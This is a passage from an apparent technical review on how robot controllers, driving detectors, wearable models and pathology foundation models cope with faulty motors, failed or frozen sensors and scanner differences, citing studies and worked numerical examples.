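Separate experts suit faults that call for very different ways of moving. A Go2 with one disabled leg can walk on the other three, but with both hind legs disabled it has to drag its body. Turrisi and colleagues found that experts with 32 units per layer did about as well as a single ordinary network with 128. But each expert learns only from simulated robots with its own fault. Four conditions already took more than 16,000 robots in parallel, so a long list of faults would take a lot of computation. On the real Go2, the team switched off both hind legs and drove the robot across flat ground on its forelegs, then restored one hind leg and drove it over rocks on three legs.

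### Real trials with counts

Zhong and colleagues, who report the most useful real-world numbers, had their robot pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table, which required leaning far down and then far up. Leaning is dangerous with a bad leg because it can move the robot's weight onto that leg. They therefore added a module that uses the fault estimate to limit how far the body leans towards the faulty side. In one simulated reach with a weak front calf motor, the module reduced the share of the weight on that leg from 30.3% to 20.0%.

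In simulation, with one leg motor completely dead, the full system stayed upright in 80.8% of trials. The figure was 70.3% without the leaning module and 52.5% when the leg policy had no fault estimate.

Each cell of the next table covers 20 trials on the real robot. It gives the number in which the robot stayed upright, then the number in which it also placed the object.

| Table height | Weakened motor | Dead motor | Locked joint |
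|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20, 19 | 20, 18 | 19, 16 |
| 75 cm | 20, 18 | 19, 16 | 17, 14 |
| 90 cm | 19, 16 | 16, 13 | 14, 9 |

Training had included weak and dead motors but no locked joints, so the last column shows results for a kind of fault not seen in training. At the highest table, the robot stayed up in 14 of 20 trials (Wilson interval 48% to 85%) and placed the object in 9 (26% to 66%). Zhong and colleagues attribute the low placement rate to the leaning module, which kept the body out of the extreme posture the task needs. Accepting fewer placements to avoid falls is sensible, because a robot that falls can injure people and break.

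The columns may differ in which joint was faulty as well as in the type of fault. In the photographs and descriptions, the dead motor is in a front thigh and the locked joint is in a rear calf, and calf faults were the hardest in simulation. If the counted trials used the same pairing, part of the drop in the last column is due to the choice of joint rather than the locking. All the trials involved a single fault.

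Gravina and colleagues show the real 68-kilogram Kyon robot continuing to walk after a rear knee motor lost power mid-stride. A heavy robot can't avoid falling by taking many quick steps, so their policy also controls how often it steps. In simulation, the robot often switched to a three-legged gait after a knee fault, but when a hip motor failed, the affected leg could still help with balance.

### Faults absent from training

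The locked joints in Zhong's trials were new to the policy, but they resembled the familiar fault of a dead motor because both produce less movement than the policy commanded. *CAPABLE* (2026) tests how much this kind of resemblance helps a policy for a simulated robot arm. The policy had trained with locked joints, and the test applied other faults to a joint that had always been healthy in training. It did better than a comparison policy with memory when the joint had extra friction or damping, or locked later in the task, but not when the motor was partly weakened or the joint's range was restricted. *CAPABLE*'s explanation is that friction and damping suppress movement as a lock does, whereas a weakened motor still produces some movement and a restricted joint moves freely until it reaches its limit.

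The design of a network can help it handle a familiar kind of fault in an unfamiliar joint. Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, used the same weights to process each leg, so that what the policy learns from one broken leg is available for the others. They trained the policy on a simulated six-legged robot with one of three motors disabled at a time, then tested it with each of nine other motors disabled. It never fell in 20 seconds. An RMA policy with the same training fell in seven of the nine cases, after 2.3 to 7.5 seconds on average. Guo and Gao's policy fell in four of the nine when they gave each leg its own learned label, which lets the network treat the legs differently.

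A real Go1, with one leg weakened and a hind leg partly locked by a string, walked 2.8 metres in ten seconds under their policy and did not move under the RMA policy. This is a harsh test of RMA, which relies on wide variation in training and here got very little, but it illustrates well what happens when an engineer trains a standard adaptive controller on only a few faults.

A classifier is the most vulnerable to new faults, because it can only choose from the conditions on its list. If a front and a hind leg fail together, Turrisi and colleagues' robot has no expert for that combination and will walk with one trained for a different condition.

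Some faults leave the arm unable to do the task, however well the controller infers them. Even the model that Arslan and Erkent supplied with the health of each joint had a 0% success rate on some tasks when the weakness in the shoulder or elbow was most severe.

### When experience misleads the policy

A controller can infer little about its hardware when the robot has barely moved. Akkaya and colleagues noticed, though they did not count the drops, that their real robot hand tended to drop the cube early in a trial and again after it had been stuck on one face for a while. They suspect that several seconds with an almost motionless cube had displaced what the controller's memory held about flipping. An operator can reduce the risk by having an idle machine make a few harmless test movements before it starts work.

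The opposite problem arises when the hardware changes and the memory is still full of experience with the old body. A sliding window solves this by dropping old readings. With the 20 steps that Li, Ai and colleagues use, every reading from before the change is gone after 0.4 seconds, and in their simulations the estimates settled on the new values in that time. However, the estimate can never draw on more than 0.4 seconds of evidence. A policy with a longer memory has to learn when to discard old information, and it can learn this only if the hardware sometimes changes within a training episode. Kumar and colleagues redrew the simulated parameters with a probability of 0.004 at each step, or about every 2.5 seconds. Gravina and colleagues let the motor fail at a random moment in each episode. Basic domain randomisation gives no such practice because it keeps the hardware fixed for the whole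 episode. This makes it more plausible that the OpenAI hand's controller was still relying on its memory of the intact joint.

Faulty sensors can mislead the inference, because the policy judges its motors by the sensor readings. Suppose a joint is healthy but its angle sensor has a gain of 0.7. The policy commands 5 degrees, the joint moves 5 degrees, and the sensor reads 3.5. A motor at 70% of its strength would produce the same reading, so a policy that has trained on weak motors will raise its command to 7.1 degrees. The sensor then reads 5 degrees, as the policy intended, but the joint has moved 2.1 degrees too far. A policy without memory would have moved the joint correctly. To tell the two faults apart, the robot needs a second source of information about the joint, such as a camera pointed at the arm.

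## Working with a sensor missing

A second sensor can show that the first one is wrong and keep a machine working when the first one fails completely. How well this works depends on how the controller combines the two readings and whether it detects the failure.

### Combining two sensors

Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a camera, whose typical error is 1 metre, and a radar, whose typical error is 2 metres. If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weighted average gives each sensor a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. That is 1 for the camera and 0.25 for the radar, or 0.8 and 0.2 once they are scaled to add up to one. The combined error is

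1/sqrt(1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.89 m,

a little better than the camera alone.

If the camera stops sending images and the car drops it from the average, the error rises to the radar's 2 metres. If the camera freezes instead, the car keeps using the distance from its last image, with a weight of 0.8. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that distance is 5 metres out of date after half a second, which shifts the estimate by 0.8 × 5 = 4 metres.

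The average stays more accurate than the radar alone until the frozen image is about 2.2 metres out of date. Beyond that, the average is less accurate because it weights the old image as if it were new. Even at 5 metres, the camera would be slightly useful if its weight were reduced to 0.13, which suits an error of that size in an unknown direction. The combined error would then be 1.9 metres.

A blank reading can also do harm if the controller treats it as a measurement. If the vehicle is 50 metres away and the failed camera reads zero, the original weights give a distance estimate of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10 metres. Dropping a sensor means removing its reading and rescaling the other weights. A learned model does something equivalent only if its training included missing sensors.

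### How a model comes to rely on one sensor

A neural network is not given the size of each sensor's error, and it usually learns from data in which every sensor works. When one sensor is far more precise than the others, the network can reach nearly its best score from that sensor alone, so training does little to improve how it uses the rest. By the formula above, a sensor with an error of 0.1 metres would get 99.75% of the weight when combined with the radar.

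Losing one sensor can make a driving system's object detection fail almost completely, even when its other sensors still work. Many driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, by converting the data from both into features on a shared overhead map. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, compared such detectors by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects in the right place and penalises false alarms. BEVFusion-MIT scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.2 without cameras and 0.0 without LiDAR. None of the seven standard fusion detectors in the comparison scored above 0.1 without LiDAR.

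A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same data, so the camera images still held useful information. In the earlier notation, B(h) was at least 32.6, while J(π, h) was zero.

One cause may be a hidden dependence on LiDAR to interpret camera images, which prevents the camera from serving as a backup. Zhang and colleagues' own detector has two ways of placing image features on the map, one guided by LiDAR distances and one that uses images alone. When they removed the LiDAR and sent all the image features through the LiDAR-guided path, the detector scored 0.0, compared with 31.6 through the image-only path.

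Robot arms can depend just as heavily on one of two cameras. Suh and colleagues shifted the target object by 3 cm in only one camera's image. When the hand was within 6 cm of the object, shifting the object in the wrist camera's image moved π0.5's command 87% of the way to the command it gave when the object was shifted in both images. Shifting it in the scene camera's image moved the command only 3% of the way. At distances of 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% and 38%. Favouring the wrist camera at close range makes sense because it has the better view, but it means the scene camera can do almost nothing to correct a faulty wrist image.

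### Black and frozen cameras

In their main experiment, Suh and colleagues measured what happens when one of the two cameras fails. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, each with and without proprioception, and ran 450 simulated LIBERO episodes per condition with the fault present from the start. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Both cameras working | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
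|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For each camera, freezing the image lowered success at least as much as replacing it with a black one. Proprioception helped most when the scene camera's image was black and hardly at all when the wrist camera's image was frozen.

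Suh and colleagues hid things from one camera while leaving them physically in place. When they hid the arm and the gripper's palm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 63.3% of episodes with proprioception and 18.7% without it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% of episodes with or without proprioception, even though the scene camera still showed the objects.

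Success rates also don't show how dangerously a robot fails, which can vary widely. The table above combines three LIBERO suites. The next one covers only the Spatial suite, with 150 episodes per condition and a wrist-camera fault from the start. Each cell gives two percentages of episodes, the first for a black image and the second for a frozen one. Sustained force means more than 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, for at least a quarter of a second.

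| Model | Success | Sustained force | A joint over its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 21.3, 0.0 | 0.0, 36.0 | 0.0, 38.0 |
| π0.5 without | 0.0, 0.7 | 2.0, 30.0 | 21.3, 65.3 |
| GR00T with proprioception | 8.0, 0.0 | 3.3, 28.0 | 3.3, 82.0 |
| GR00T without | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 33.3 | 18.0, 90.0 |

The last row is the clearest comparison because GR00T without proprioception never succeeded under either fault. It still pressed hard on something in a third of the episodes with a frozen image and in none with a black one. π0.5 with proprioception also knocked other objects out of place in 42.7% of episodes with a frozen image and 5.3% with a black one. A frozen image never shows the hand reaching its target, so the model probably keeps commanding movement until the arm hits an obstacle or nears a joint limit.

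The simulator recorded the largest contact force anywhere on the robot, including forces between its own parts, but not what was touching what. The force figures therefore don't count injuries or breakages.

Once the gripper had closed on an object, models without proprioception dropped it more often when the wrist camera's image went black than when it froze. With a black image, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of episodes and GR00T in 42.7%, compared with 6.7% for both with a frozen image. With proprioception, the drop rates under a black image were only 4.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T. The proprioceptive readings include the positions of the two fingers, which probably helped the models keep the gripper closed.

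The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 with proprioception never succeeded when the wrist camera froze at the start, but it succeeded in 69.3% of episodes when the camera froze after the gripper had closed. By then the robot had done the part of the task that most needs a close view.

The ten-trial tests on the real WidowX arm also included frozen cameras. With proprioception, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with healthy cameras, nine with a black scene camera and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial with a black or frozen wrist camera. The Wilson interval for five successes in ten is 24% to 76%, so the difference between the black and frozen scene cameras could be chance. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have, which the success rate does not show. In simulation, freezing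 drove joints closer to their limits, but the real trials did not consistently repeat this result.

### Why noisy pose readings looked harmless

In LIBERO-RIG, heavy noise in the reported hand pose left the average success rate unchanged. This is consistent with the evidence that proprioception matters, because the cameras in those tests were healthy. The images already show where the arm is, so the pose adds little until a camera fails. Suh and colleagues' models also did about as well without proprioception as with it when both cameras worked.

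Cui and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much the noise changed each model's first command, before any movement could alter the images. For OpenVLA-OFT, the harshest noise changed it by about 7% of a typical command. For π0.5, the change was no larger than the model's normal random variation. Only X-VLA, which needs the current hand position to set its absolute targets, changed its command substantially.

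A simpler explanation for the π0.5 result may be that the noise never reached the network. Cui and colleagues list π0.5 among the models that receive the pose, but Suh and colleagues point out that the publicly released LIBERO version does not use proprioception. If Cui and colleagues tested that version, their result would not apply to the one that Suh and colleagues trained to use joint readings.

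Neither group corrupted the pose and a camera at the same time. A policy that falls back on its pose readings when a camera goes black should perform worse if those readings are noisy. A fault in the pose readings sent to the policy could therefore go unnoticed for months, then cause a failure when the camera breaks. Testers have to check a backup sensor with the main sensor switched off.

### Hiding sensors during training

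Modality dropout hides one kind of sensor input at random during training, so that the model learns to do without it. Suh and colleagues applied it to π0.5 by replacing one camera's image with a black one in 20% of training samples. Blacking out the scene camera in training raised success from 22% to 94% when that camera's image was black, and from 2.7% to 53% when it was frozen. Blacking out the wrist camera in training raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% when that camera's image was black, and from 0% to 30% when it was frozen. The training did not measurably reduce success with healthy cameras, which stayed between 93% and 95%.

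The protection π0.5 gained from training with blackouts of the scene camera did not extend to the wrist camera. With a black wrist camera, it succeeded in only 14% of episodes. When training divided the blackouts between the two cameras, π0.5 succeeded in 86% of episodes with a black scene camera and 68% with a black wrist camera, but in only 13% with a frozen scene camera and 9% with a frozen wrist camera.

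Training can also make failures more harmful. After training on wrist-camera blackouts, π0.5 without proprioception still failed every time with a frozen wrist camera, and the share of time it spent touching objects other than its target rose from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Frozen cameras are hard to train for because an old image looks like any other. Suh and colleagues continued training the released π0.5 with old images in about 6% of samples. Success rose only from 0% to 7.3% with a frozen scene camera and stayed at zero with a frozen wrist camera.

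Modality dropout can substantially reduce the performance of a network that was not designed for it. The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' detection scores. UniBEV, CMT and MEFormer are earlier designs for coping with missing sensors, and Grace-BEV is Zhang and colleagues' own.

| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with modality dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
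| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Plain modality dropout lowered BEVFusion-MIT's score by 10.8 points with both sensors working. It also lowered the score without cameras, even though the network had been trained on that situation. The loss may therefore reflect poor training more than an unavoidable trade-off for robustness. CMT trains with the same mix of inputs (half with both sensors, a quarter with cameras only and a quarter with LiDAR only) and scores higher than BEVFusion-MIT in every column.

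Grace-BEV works by training the weaker sensor first. Its image-only path learns to detect objects without any LiDAR. The parts that merge the sensors then train while both sensors' own networks stay fixed, and finally everything trains together. A small router network looks at the LiDAR features and chooses a number α between 0 and 1, which mixes the two sets of image features:

F = α·F_guided + (1 − α)·F_image-only.

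The average α fell from 0.81 with a healthy LiDAR to about 0.49 with none. Another learned filter then scales the LiDAR and image features at each point of the map. Without LiDAR, the complete detector scored 32.8, about the same as the camera-only detector's 32.6. The additions increased processing time by only 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

Training has to include the failure the system is meant to handle. Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV scored 5.2 when every training sample had included it, 22.1 when a tenth of the samples lacked it, and 32.8 when a quarter did. Another detector, *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with a dropout probability of 15% and kept 67.3% of its score without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras, compared with 48% and 93% for Grace-BEV.

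*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes driving networks that also did worse with a corrupted second sensor than with one sound sensor alone. A network that gave less weight to image features it estimated to be less reliable lost 1.2 points at labelling the whole scene when sensors failed, while a comparison method lost about 5.

None of these methods helps much when the same cause disables both sensors. In the heaviest simulated snow, which corrupted the images and added false laser returns, Grace-BEV raised BEVFusion-MIT's score from 0.5 to only 2.5.

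Detection scores are also a poor guide to how well a car will drive. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that a LiDAR detector could lose much of its accuracy without causing a driving failure, while a brief missed detection could be enough for a collision. In *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), a model that plans the car's path directly from images had a collision rate of 0.09% with all its cameras, 0.22% with only the front view, and 1.83% with blank images. The low rate with blank images is weak evidence that the car could drive safely without cameras, because the test used recorded drives, in which the car's own speed and direction already predict much of the path that the human driver took.

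### Wearables with half their data missing

Data from smartwatches and fitness trackers normally has gaps, because people take the device off, the battery runs down, and the software switches sensors off to save power. In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues at Google (2025) collected 1.6 million day-long recordings from five sensors, including an optical pulse sensor and an accelerometer, which measures movement. No recording was complete, and on average 49% of the data was missing.

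The usual remedy is to fill the gaps with estimates, such as a straight line between the last reading and the next. A model trained on the result can't tell invented values from measured ones. LSM-2 instead learns from the gaps as they are, in a form of masked training:

1. The software divides each of 26 signals into ten-minute pieces and marks the missing ones.
2. It hides some of the remaining pieces as well. It picks one of three patterns at random: 80% of all pieces, every signal for half of the day, or half of the signals for the whole day.
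3. The network receives only the visible pieces and reconstructs the rest.
4. Training reduces the error on the pieces that the software hid, because only for these does it know the right answer.

The three patterns imitate noise, a watch left on a table, and a sensor switched off. Xu and colleagues then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output for each task. They compared the network with LSM-1, their earlier model, which was trained on data with the gaps filled in. The table lists F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms.

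| Task and input | LSM-1 | LSM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising 20 activities, all sensors | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The same without the accelerometer | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Predicting high blood pressure, all sensors | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| The same without the pulse sensor | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Masked training barely reduced performance on ordinary recordings, and LSM-2 did better in 11 of 12 tests with a sensor or part of the day removed. It still lost more than half its activity score without the accelerometer, the main source of information about movement. Robustness to gaps is only one consideration in choosing a model. A conventional network trained only to recognise activities scored 0.73 with all sensors, far above both models.

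All the recordings came from similar devices and contained one value per minute, so they do not show how the method would work on the rapid raw signals that a robot uses.

### Replacing and repairing images

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to correct its input instead. Suh and colleagues' second remedy replaced the faulty camera's features inside the network with the average features of fault-free images. The replacement began when an image was completely black or identical to the previous one.

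When the scene camera was frozen from the start, this raised π0.5's success rate from 6% to 68% and reduced unwanted contact. When the scene camera was black, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot displaced other objects in 13.3% of episodes, up from 6.7%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the average features as a real view and act on them, whereas a black image tends to suppress movement.

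When the wrist camera froze around the moment of grasping, replacing its image with an average of unrelated images lowered success from 69% to 47%. The old close-up was still more useful than the average, so, as in the car example, a recent image can be worth keeping.

In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) simulated glare or dirt on the lens in 691 recorded driving scenes with a road user in the car's path. They placed the effect either over that road user or at a matching place elsewhere in the image. The driving models they tested changed their plans only when the road user was covered. In those cases, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or accelerated, while Qwen-Drive slowed down.

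The repair method stores the last clean frame from each camera. It compares each new frame with the stored one and flags areas that have become overexposed or have lost most of their texture. If the damage covers up to a quarter of the image, it fills those areas from the stored frame; otherwise, it uses the whole stored frame. This lowered the collision rate in the conditions that had raised it and did not significantly increase it on clean images.

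Reusing a stored frame can help even though frozen cameras are dangerous. In Guo and Song's test of lasting damage, the stored frame was 2 seconds old, and each model made only one plan from it. Suh and colleagues' robots kept acting on the same frozen image, for up to 15 seconds in simulation and just over two minutes on the real arm. Guo and Song's models also had only cameras, as does Tesla's driving system, whereas in the earlier example a radar still measured the distance. For a camera-only model, a pedestrian shown in a slightly wrong place is better than no pedestrian. Guo and Song did not test how long this remains true as the car drives on.

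Restoration software tries to reconstruct the current image. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of clean and damaged frames. The network learned to match the clean frame's pixels and structure, and to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. The researchers placed it between the camera and the robot's model. The table gives success rates in percent without and with restoration.

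| Image | π0.5 on LIBERO | SmolVLA on Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90, 89 | 58, 47 |
| Black lines over half the image | 2, 87 | 20.6, 32.2 |
| Black square in the centre | 65, 89 | 33, 40.6 |
| Water drops | 68, 87 | 40, 43.3 |
| Random noise | 87, 79 | 27.6, 34.6 |

Meta-World is another set of simulated tasks, and SmolVLA is a much smaller model than π0.5. Restoration recovered π0.5's performance under the black lines but lowered it under random noise, which the model had already tolerated well. The recovery from the black square must have come from the restoration network filling the square with what usually appears there, since no software can recover what a camera did not record. The network was trained on frames from successful runs of the same tasks, so it might guess less well in an unfamiliar kitchen.

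Whether to leave restoration on all the time depends on how often the images are damaged. If it lowers success by c points on clean images and raises it by g points on damaged ones, it improves average success only when the damaged share is above c/(c + g). For π0.5 and the black lines, c is 1 and g is 85, so restoration raises average success if just over 1% of images are damaged. For SmolVLA, c is 11 and g is 11.6, so nearly half the images would have to be damaged. Restoration also delays each image by 10 to 50 milliseconds, and 50 milliseconds is a full control step at 20 commands per second. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest running it only after detecting damage, which would avoid most of the loss on clean images if the detector rarely raised false alarms.

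## Using one model on many different devices

A device that works correctly can still cause a model to make errors if it differs from the device used to collect the training data. Such differences arise when hospitals buy slide scanners from several makers, people record sound on different phones, or factories replace one robot arm with another. Engineers can usually examine a new device before anyone relies on it, so they can use remedies that would come too late for a camera that freezes during a task.

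### Two scanners and one threshold

Suppose a hospital's software scores tissue samples and flags every score of 0.5 or more as cancer. For a sample with true value x, the old scanner reports x and the new one reports 0.9x + 0.1. A sample with a true value of 0.45 is below the threshold on the old scanner, but the new one reports 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505, so the software flags it. The same happens to every sample with a true value between about 0.444 and 0.5.

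The new scanner still puts all samples in the right order, because a higher x always gives a higher reading. The AUC, a common measure of diagnostic software, is the probability that a randomly chosen sample with cancer scores higher than one without. It depends only on the order, so it is identical for the two scanners, and a test that reports only AUC will not reveal the problem.

### Four remedies

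Calibration converts the readings of every device to a common scale. A technician scans two reference samples with known values, say 0.2 and 0.8, and the new scanner reads 0.28 and 0.82. The line through these points has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1, so the software can recover the true value from any reading y with

x = (y − 0.1)/0.9.

Calibration leaves the model unchanged, and anyone can check the correction with a third sample. But it requires reference samples, and no formula can restore detail that a cheaper scanner didn't record.

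Engineers can also imitate other devices in training, for example by applying a random slope and offset to the pixel values of each training image. This is domain randomisation applied to recorded data, and it requires nothing from the new device. However, a model that receives only the number 0.505 can't determine whether it comes from a 0.505 sample on the old scanner or a 0.45 sample on the new one. It needs a reference elsewhere in the image, such as blank glass beside the tissue, which reveals the offset because it reads 0 on the old scanner and 0.1 on the new one.

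A model that receives the device's name as an extra input can learn a separate correction for each scanner, here a threshold of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Training a separate copy of the model for each device has the same effect. Either method suits a hospital with three scanners and labelled slides from all of them, but neither provides a correction for a fourth scanner that arrives later.

Training can teach a model to ignore device differences by penalising it when scans of the same sample from different devices produce different outputs. The model then doesn't need to be told which device produced a scan, and it may also work on new scanners. But it could avoid the penalty by giving every sample the same output, so training has to balance the penalty against accuracy.

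### When matching averages hides sicker patients

Shifting each hospital's readings until all hospitals have the same average requires no reference samples, but it assumes that the hospitals treat similar patients.

Suppose the average true value is 0.3 at a hospital with the old scanner and 0.5 at a hospital with the new one, which treats sicker patients. The second hospital's readings average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. Matching the averages lowers every reading there by 0.25, although the scanner caused only 0.05 of the difference and the patients caused the other 0.20. A patient there with a true value of 0.6 gets a reading of 0.64, which the software would have flagged, but the correction lowers it to 0.39.

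Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured this effect on real slides. The task was to distinguish dividing cells, which indicate how fast a tumour grows, from similar-looking ones. The dataset contained 4,435 cells from 150 breast cancer cases, 50 from each of three scanners. They trained small networks on images from two scanners and tested them on images from the third.

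One way to set the threshold on the new scanner was to keep the share of positive cells the same as on the training scanners. This method worked well when the true share was similar. When Gao and colleagues resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were dividing, its F1 score was 0.061 to 0.083 lower than that of their own method.

The method uses a large, slow model as a reference to correct a small one. It runs both models on a few unlabelled images from the new scanner, then adds one number, b, to all of the small model's raw scores so that the two models' average probabilities are equal. This preserves real differences between patients because the large model's average comes from the same patients' images. With five images, or about 150 cells, the result was within 0.005 of that from a threshold chosen with the true labels. The method depends on the large model being reliable on the new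 scanner. In this test, the best large model had an F1 score of 0.814 there, compared with 0.725 for the small network trained to copy it.

The opposite mistake is to attribute a change caused by the scanner to a difference between patients. Some standard methods estimate how common the disease is from the model's scores, assuming that the equipment is unchanged. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the small network classified only 21% as positive, and these methods estimated 4 to 9%. Their F1 scores were 0.52 to 0.55, much worse than with no correction. The two causes can't be separated using scores alone, but they can be by scanning the same slides on both machines, because the patients are then identical.

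### Do large pathology models still carry the scanner's signature?

Pathologists diagnose cancer from scanned images of thin, stained slices of tissue. A model trained on images from one scanner can be much less accurate on images from another. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained detectors of dividing cells on images from 200 breast tumours and four scanners. When each detector was trained on images from one scanner, the average F1 score was 0.683 on test images from the same scanner and 0.325 on test images from a different one.

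Researchers hoped that foundation models would solve this problem. These large networks learn from huge collections of unlabelled slides to turn each patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called features. A hospital then trains a small classifier on the features for its own task.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether the features reflect the disease or the hospital. For each of 2,000 patches they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and computed

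R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital).

If 30 of the 50 share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, R is 0.75. Nine of the ten models tested scored below 1, and the best, Virchow2, scored 1.2. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the hospital for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%.

*PathoROB*, a larger benchmark from some of the same researchers, covers 20 models and 34 medical centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 models (*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, 2025). Correcting the features afterwards reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not remove it. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, describes a case where a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated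 with healthy tissue.

Hospitals also cut and stain tissue differently, so neither study isolates the scanner's effect. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, isolated it by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five machines. They built classifiers on 14 models for five tasks, including tumour grade. The AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the classifications changed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the classifications from all scanners match and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85. The predicted probabilities shifted between scanners while the ranking of patients mostly stayed the same, as in the example with the threshold of 0.5.

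Two of the five scanners were the same product, and nearly every model produced almost identical features from their scans. A hospital that can buy the same scanner again therefore avoids most of the variation between scanners.

Figures for agreement between scanners need to be reported with accuracy, because a model can be consistent without being accurate. An old network trained on everyday photographs had the smallest feature differences between scanners, but only because it gave all the slides similar features. Its predictions for one protein marker were also fairly consistent across scanners, but only 8.8% of the patients were positive for that marker, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "negative" would be consistent on any scanner.

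### Training pathology models to ignore the scanner

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, kept the foundation models fixed and changed how they trained the small classifiers. They had 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients, including many slides scanned on several machines. They first found that a simple classifier could identify the scanner from the features of eight foundation models in 98.6 to 100% of cases, even for patients from a different study.

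One method for classifying tissue scans adds two penalties to the usual training. The first grows when the classifier's internal features differ between two scans of the same tissue, and the second grows when its final scores differ. The test used two slides per patient from a bowel cancer trial, one prepared and scanned in Britain and the other prepared in Norway and scanned on five machines. With ordinary training, the classifier predicted the same outcome for two images from the same patient in about 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the foundation model. With the penalties, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight models.

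Accuracy also improved, most clearly in predicting whether an early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, agreement rose from 80% to 97% and the AUC from 0.63 to 0.73. A likely reason is that the scanner's signature had been misleading the classifier. Too heavy a penalty lowered accuracy, and the best weight varied from 7.5 to 150 between models and tasks, so users have to tune the weight on their own data. The penalty on final scores produced most of the gain in robustness.

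Others have changed the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA and applies it to seven models. The training data show the same tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners. At each step, the model receives a patch from one combination of stain and scanner and has to pick out the same tissue among 900 patches from another. Because all 900 share one scanner and one stain, the model cannot use the scanner's signature to find the match and has to rely on the tissue.

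Training excluded two scanners and three stains. On combinations that included at least one of these, the models found the matching patch among 256 candidates in 99.1 to 99.7% of cases when only the scanner differed, compared with 75.2 to 97.8% before. This is good evidence of transfer to unseen scanners, although the test used the same tissue locations as the training. For several models, classifiers built on the new features gave less accurate probabilities than before, which matters for any hospital that uses a fixed threshold. SPECTRA builds on *ScanGen*, from *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025), which applied a similar penalty while training a classifier for one task.

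Features can also be calibrated. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses other regions of the same slide to predict how the scanner has shifted the features of the region of interest. The method is trained on paired scans but needs only one scan once trained. It brought features from different scanners 16.3 to 38.5% closer together, so most of the gap remained.

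Changing the scanner has little effect on performance in some tasks. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, the average overlap between a network's tumour outlines and the correct outlines was 82.9% on the worst of five scanners and 84.6% on the best. Outlining a tumour depends on large structures, which may be less affected by changes in colour or sharpness than the details of single cells are.

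How much performance drops on a different scanner also depends on the type of imaging. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared MRI, X-ray and CT and found a drop in 11 of 14 settings, on average most severe for MRI and minimal for CT. CT machines report density on a shared scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, whereas the brightness of an ordinary MRI image has no fixed unit. The result is consistent with factory calibration preventing much of the loss.

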